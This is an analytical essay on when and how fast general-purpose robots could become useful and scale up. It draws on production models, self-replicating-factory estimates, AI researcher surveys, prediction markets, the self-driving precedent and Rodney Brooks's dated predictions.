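Todd thinks converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If manufacturers could turn half of that capacity by weight into 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds up. He thinks this might take less than five years. Without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year.

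A robot's weight is a poor guide to how easily a car plant can make it. A humanoid with six planetary reducers, the number in Denain and Rivière's parts list, would need far more precise gearing per kilogram than a car. Making a billion such robots a year would take 6 billion reducers, about 2,000 times current production. One reader, whose comment Todd reprints, argues that robots have more in common with surgical machines or chip-making equipment than with cars. Workers would have to calibrate each body, and hundreds of suppliers would have to expand together, which the reader expects to take 20 years.

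In a more optimistic reply to *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a LessWrong user guesses that a war economy devoted to humanoids could increase production about tenfold a year. At that rate, production would go from 16,000 to a billion in under five years. The guess is based on the first year or two of wartime aircraft production, after which growth slowed to roughly a doubling each year. Nobody has shown that suppliers of precision parts could sustain tenfold growth. At the 2.8-fold annual growth that Denain and Rivière found for fighters, reaching a billion would take more than ten years.

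### Robots that build robots

Growth could be faster still if robots built more robots, factories and power stations. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, forecasts that AI would first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers better. Robots would then gradually replace those workers until automated factories could make everything needed to build more automated factories.

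Forethought estimates the doubling time of such an economy in two ways. One is to divide the value of physical capital by the value it produces in a year. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 (printed as billions in the note), which gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

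The other estimate, from Forethought, assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Its work is worth six times an American manual worker's pay because it is assumed to work three times as many hours as the average worker and produce twice as much per hour. Robots at a quarter of human speed produce an eighth as much per hour as Forethought assumes. Building new factories quickly would lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, but cheaper planning and design could bring it back to about one. Forethought's main text gives a final estimate of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

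Growth would accelerate if experience made robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects, based on learning rates in other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would approach infinity within six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must eventually stop the acceleration. Forethought suggests a limit of days or weeks per doubling, by analogy with fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks.

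Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on each industry's machinery and buildings. He then calculates the fastest the whole economy could grow if machines supplied all the labour and industries reinvested everything they produced.

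A simplified economy with one product shows the principle. Let a be the materials, energy and replacement parts that a dollar of yearly output uses up, and b the machinery and buildings needed to produce it. The economy can reinvest the remaining 1 − a, so its growth rate is

g = (1 − a) / b

With invented values of 0.5 for a and 0.6 for b, g is 83% a year and output doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 10 months. If people consume half of the surplus, the doubling time rises to about 20 months. With many industries, forecasters also have to find the mix of products that grows fastest, because a shortage of one product limits the rest.

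With the real tables, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result, because they make up a small part of total output. He gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests only half of its output. Growth would start more slowly, because few of the necessary machines exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

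Energy seriously constrains the fastest versions of this idea. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong objects that Forethought may greatly underestimate how long a solar-powered factory would need to copy itself. Such a factory cannot double in days if its panels take months to generate the energy used to make them. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out. He estimates that the doubling time would be closer to two years than one if people also refused to burn coal and gas.

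Binder is less worried about minerals or demand. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher extraction costs would have little effect on growth. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times current physical output, so demand would last through several doublings of output. Todd's reservations about demand concern an earlier stage, when employers will buy fewer robots if the robots work badly and a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs.

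Tasks that robots cannot do are a harder problem. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This works only if those workers can learn the task and the rest of the process can pause while they do it. If the task is inserting a connector halfway along a fast production line, a person has to stand at every line, and the factory loses much of the benefit of running day and night.

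Binder's argument also depends on his claim that an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots, with hardware no longer the bottleneck. Teleoperation supports this claim, since people can already do skilled work through simple grippers. GPT-6 Astra's results cast doubt on it, because the model failed to insert a plug with a physical robot despite its broad abilities. But Binder is describing a much more capable system, and better sensors or training on demonstrations might solve the problem.

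Even a working technology can take years to spread. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will need years to replace most taxis because the company still has to obtain vehicles and regulatory approval. Binder replies that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AI capable of human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His growth rate applies only after such AI arrives, so employers and governments cannot use it to predict when the robots will come.

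## Forecasts from experts, prediction platforms and past technologies

Cost models estimate how fast robots could spread once they work, but forecasters must estimate separately when that will happen. Some forecasters ask AI researchers, some pool the estimates of volunteers on forecasting platforms, and others look at how long earlier technologies took to get from a good demonstration to a useful product.

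### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about the same physical tasks several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers (21% of those invited) answered in 2016. Each of the 32 tasks had at least 24 respondents.

Three tasks required a robot: folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with hardware not specialised for the job, and running on two legs to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre street race.

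According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers' forecasts were mid-2021 for laundry and 2026 for both LEGO and the race. Robots had done none of these when the magazine scored the forecasts. The researchers also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, which Asterisk says it could do in 2021. They had expected laundry folding about five years before simple programming, but programming came first.

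In February 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* similarly found that AI had advanced faster in writing and coding than the surveyed researchers expected, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

The laundry forecast is still hard to score. No robot Rivière and Denain reviewed in February 2026 had shown the speed the survey required. But the later surveys, which repeated the task, counted it as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and outsiders can't rule out that a lab could do so.

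Some of this evidence is thin. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 in which the median forecast for laundry was five years, or about 2024. That figure appears to come from only three people who had also answered in 2016, and their answers ranged from two years to ten.

The later AI Impacts surveys were much larger, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In 2023, each task received around 250 estimates. Respondents that year gave laundry folding at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. That is at most 12 years later than the 2016 forecast, since ten years is an upper limit.

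Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for laundry and LEGO moved earlier by more than those for most other tasks, while the date for the running race moved later. ChatGPT came out in between, so enthusiasm about language models may have affected forecasts for robots too. The 2023 survey also added the task of wiring a new house from a one-sentence instruction. Respondents put it much later than laundry, and it was one of the few tasks they did not expect within ten years.

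Forecasts for whole occupations show a similar split between physical and mental work. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected full automation to come later for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants than respondents in 2016 had, and earlier for AI researchers.

These respondents know more about AI than about robotics. The 2023 survey invited people who had published at any of five AI conferences or in one AI journal, none of which specialises in robotics. Their errors since 2016 suggest that their dates for physical tasks are somewhat too early.

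### How wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, answers from the first group implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and answers from the second implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Both groups came from the same population, so the difference in wording alone doubled the forecast time.

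Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. With both versions combined, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Respondents may have thought of different obstacles when they imagined a whole job, or the earlier questions may have influenced them.

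The results also depend on the statistical method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Readers can't see these choices when only a median date is reported.

Readers can also disagree about whether a forecast covers robots. In a survey of people interested in AI, half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* defines this as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* seems to describe the same survey but limits the definition to cognitive tasks. The 2030 date can be read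 as a forecast for robots only under Epoch AI's definition.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the project began in June 2025 and that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The first three surveys covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact.

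The closest thing to a robotics question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel survey seems to be a choice between three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slowest scenario, autonomous systems in advanced factories do precise, repetitive tasks that require little adaptability, such as handling silicon wafers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even this scenario assumes very rapid progress in other areas, so someone who expects less progress has no suitable answer.

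The institute first reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance, but later corrected this wording. It had asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A panel member who thinks progress will fall between two scenarios might answer 50% for each without being unsure about the outcome. The figure also covers many developments besides robots, so it is weak evidence of when robots will become useful.

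In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so the forecast does not show when robots could do physical work.

### Prediction platforms

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and receive scores for accuracy, has several questions about robots. Each needs resolution criteria, the conditions for declaring that the event has happened. For example, the question about a robot that can change a baby's nappy requires the robot to be on sale to the public and to do the job reliably, safely and without help.

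*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a play-money market on the same subject, has less demanding criteria in one respect, because nobody has to sell the robot. Someone only has to develop it and document its abilities publicly and credibly.

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot | – | August 2032 (October 2025, 53 forecasters) |
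| The same before 2030, on the play-money market | 67% (January 2025) | 49% (December 2025) |
| Robot on sale that can change a nappy | June 2040 (October 2024, 17 forecasters) | July 2041 (October 2025) |
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video, before 2030 | 45% (October 2025) | 74% (July 2026, 112 forecasters) |
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 4.7 million (November 2024, 17 forecasters) | 3.5 million (October 2025, 23 forecasters) |
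| General-purpose manipulator under $1,000 | – | July 2032 (November 2025, 33 forecasters) |

During 2025, forecasters became less optimistic about household robots, but by mid-2026 they were much more confident about cheap ones. These views can both be reasonable, because a robot could sell for under $20,000 long before it can tidy a house. Metaculus's reasons for the high probability of a robot under that price include mass production in China and the fact that many robots already cost less.

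The two platforms also disagree. Metaculus forecasters give a 50% chance that the household robot will arrive between April 2029 and June 2038, with 25% on either side. Interpolating between the lower limit and the median gives about a 30% chance before 2030, whereas the play-money market had 49% two months later. The exact criteria may differ, and neither group risks real money.

The volunteers' sales forecast looks too high. If humanoid shipments grow steadily between Goldman Sachs's forecasts for 2026 and 2030, they will total about 1.8 million over those five years. The volunteers expected nearly twice as many for domestic tasks alone. There were only 23 volunteers, so a few enthusiasts could have raised the median considerably.

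Most of these forecasts also predate the experiments in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots, so they may have changed by December 2026.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for general-purpose robots, since they also have to perceive a varied world and act in it safely. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007, robot cars drove through mock city streets in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2012, Brooks took his first ride on a Californian highway in one of the Google cars that preceded Waymo.

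In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks reviewed 20 predictions of rapid progress that he had collected from company leaders, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen had deadlines that had passed by the end of 2025, some by as much as seven years, and none of those 18 had come true.

Waymo opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Brooks cites an estimate that it had about 1,800 cars in five American cities by August 2025. A year later, he wrote that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco. Even 10,000 driverless taxis would be less than 0.004% of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States.

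The lag from demonstration to paid service depends on which demonstration you count from. The last column adds each lag to 2025, the year Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

| Starting point for cars | Years until the paid service of 2020 | Same lag for household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway drive near Munich, 1987 | 33 | 2058 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 2038 |
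| Highway rides in Google's cars, 2012 | 8 | 2033 |

If robots then spread as slowly as driverless taxis, they would still be rare six years later, between 2039 and 2064.

The 25-year spread comes from the choice of starting point, which is just as debatable for robots. Robots were already stacking blocks in the early 1970s. Counting 33 years from then would have put useful household robots in the 2000s, about when Moravec tentatively expected his first universal robots.

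The 2020 date is also debatable. Brooks does not consider these services truly driverless, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that responses were delayed. Stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers to do jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open. Household robots could similarly reach the market years before they can work without human help, and a company's costs would then depend on how often they need it.

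### Whether manipulation should take as long

Most mistakes in robotic manipulation do little harm, which gives it a large advantage over driving. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a taxi company's cars need to be extremely reliable before it can remove the driver. A laundry can use a robot that spoils one towel in a hundred, as Dyna Robotics' customers already do. A factory can also put a fence around the robot, run it slowly and call a person when it gets stuck.

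Robot makers can also start with very small jobs, such as folding towels, whereas a self-driving car needs many skills before it is useful. This is why customers already pay for robots to do narrow manual work, even though no robot can look after a house.

Other differences make cars easier to automate than humanoid robots. Brooks notes that a driving program has three main controls (steering, motor torque and brakes), while a humanoid with articulated hands has around 80 joints. Roads have markings and rules that kitchens lack. Carmakers could also sell ordinary cars with cameras and record millions of people driving them. Manual work doesn't normally produce such recordings, although companies are now trying to collect them by filming people at work.

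The precedent is therefore probably too pessimistic for narrow jobs in controlled places and possibly too optimistic for a robot that can do most household chores. METR estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only every 20 months, which also suggests that progress can stay slow after a convincing demonstration. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that AI has often beaten expectations on artificial problems such as chess and the bar exam, but repeatedly fallen short of them on real roads.

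Brooks concludes from history that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When one reader objected that such cycles may be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different.

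That reply is too hasty, because Brooks himself reports that the total number of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which he had not foreseen. He also chose his historical cases, so they show that slow adoption is common but not how often it happens. Still, humanoid shipments would have to grow much faster than Falcon 9 launches did, at 80% a year, to match Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035.

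### Dated predictions and their record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given date. In his summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he closes several of them early.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes a package from a van into a house, in the laboratory | No earlier than 2025 | No plausible demonstration yet |
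| The same robot in service | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, as an expensive product | No earlier than 2030 | Open, but in danger of being too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

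Brooks concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist. His record deserves some weight because he named tasks and dates in advance and reviewed them each year.

Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks, however, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if progress is fast. It remains correct even if the event never happens. Brooks also scores his own predictions, despite his commercial interest in the question. In 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would not pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major US city before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco already appeared to do this by the start of 2025, but he does not count his prediction as a miss because of the remote staff. A stricter judge might say that he was wrong by about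 eight years.

He has also been too dismissive of working humanoids. In January 2026 he wrote that many humanoid makers had not shown their robots doing any practical work, but Agility's Digit had already been moving totes in a Georgia warehouse for a year and a half. He now predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve a lot.

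Companies have the opposite bias. In July 2024, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. In September 2026, Tesla was reportedly still struggling to build them reliably, and its sales to outside customers appear to have been small. Musk later promised that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, would do simple factory tasks by the end of 2026, but people outside the company cannot check this.

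Musk's forecasts for taxis followed a similar pattern. According to Brooks, he announced in October 2025 that Tesla's Austin service would grow to 500 cars that year, then said in November that it would only double from the original 30. He had also planned to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025, but the service reached none of them.

Some promises about robots are implausible given how many are likely to be sold. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expected 10% of US households to have robots by 2030. That would require about 13 million robots, seven times as many as Goldman Sachs expects to be bought worldwide for all purposes between 2026 and 2030.

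### Whether automated AI research could shorten the wait

Historical lags date from a time when people did all the research. Binder, Forethought and others expect AI to take over much of this work, which could make past delays a poor guide to future ones. AI systems might write better simulators, invent training methods that need fewer demonstrations, or design cheaper robot hands. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a version of this argument when it suggests that frontier models could leapfrog robotics.

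AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to speed up technological progress greatly at some point, but they were divided on how soon. When asked whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make progress more than ten times faster within five years, they gave a median answer of "even chance". The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that the pace of technology would rise dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years.

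The main reply is that physical trials and factories would set the pace. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share q of the time needed to develop a robot goes into physical work that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes everything else k times faster. A delay of T years then becomes

T · [q + (1 − q) / k]

If research becomes ten times faster but physical work does not, a 13-year delay falls to 3.6 years when physical work takes 20% of the time, 7.2 years when it takes half, and 10.7 years when it takes 80%. Even infinitely fast research could only halve the delay if physical work takes half the time.

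Nobody has measured q for robotics. Physical trials alone are unlikely to take decades, since even a small fleet of robots can run thousands in a few days. AI could also reduce the number of physical trials by testing more policies in simulation. Factories are harder to speed up, because construction alone takes months or years. Customers then need time to find out whether the robots break or hurt anyone.

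AI systems still have to become good enough at research, and METR's latest results show that they do worse on work that requires judgement. But a forecast that assumes automated research will have no effect seems too cautious. The jump in performance on simulated robot tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows that better software can abruptly change what the same robots can do.

### Combining the methods into a range

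Each forecasting method has a different weakness. Surveys draw on thousands of experts, but most do not build robots, and their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Prediction platforms update quickly, but many of their robot questions have only a few dozen forecasters. Forecasts based on past technologies account for delays that enthusiasts forget, but the predicted dates depend on the chosen starting point. Companies know their own robots best but have a reason to promise early delivery. Trend and cost models have explicit assumptions, but they cannot show when robots will reach the required skill.

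Averaging forecast dates works poorly because a single answer of "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, would push the average far into the future. They instead averaged the probabilities for each year.

The next table applies the same method to a reliable, general household robot. The Metaculus row interpolates between the published figures up to 2038 and extrapolates to 2040. The self-driving row gives equal weight to the three lags. The sceptic's row is a guess at the probabilities someone with Brooks's views might give, based on his dates for dexterity.

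| Method | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 38% | 65% | 80% |
| Self-driving lags | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 13% | 34% | 62% |

The average forecast reaches a 25% probability in late 2033 and 50% around the end of 2038, with more than a third of the probability after 2040. Removing the sceptic moves the median to early 2036, while counting the sceptic twice moves it to late 2039. The result therefore depends less on the weights than one might expect from the separate forecasts. However, all three forecasts could share an error. For example, none explicitly includes a large speed-up from automated research, which would move the range earlier.

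A working household robot would not have much effect on the economy immediately. In Denain and Rivière's fast scenario, robots supply 1% of the world's labour hours about four years after they become able to do most manual jobs. Adding four years to the median forecast for a household robot gives roughly 2042, but a robot that can run a household may not be able to do most manual jobs. If robots spread as slowly as driverless taxis have so far, reaching 1% would take much longer. Workplace robots could also reach 1% sooner, without being able to do housework, because employers can buy a different machine for each job.
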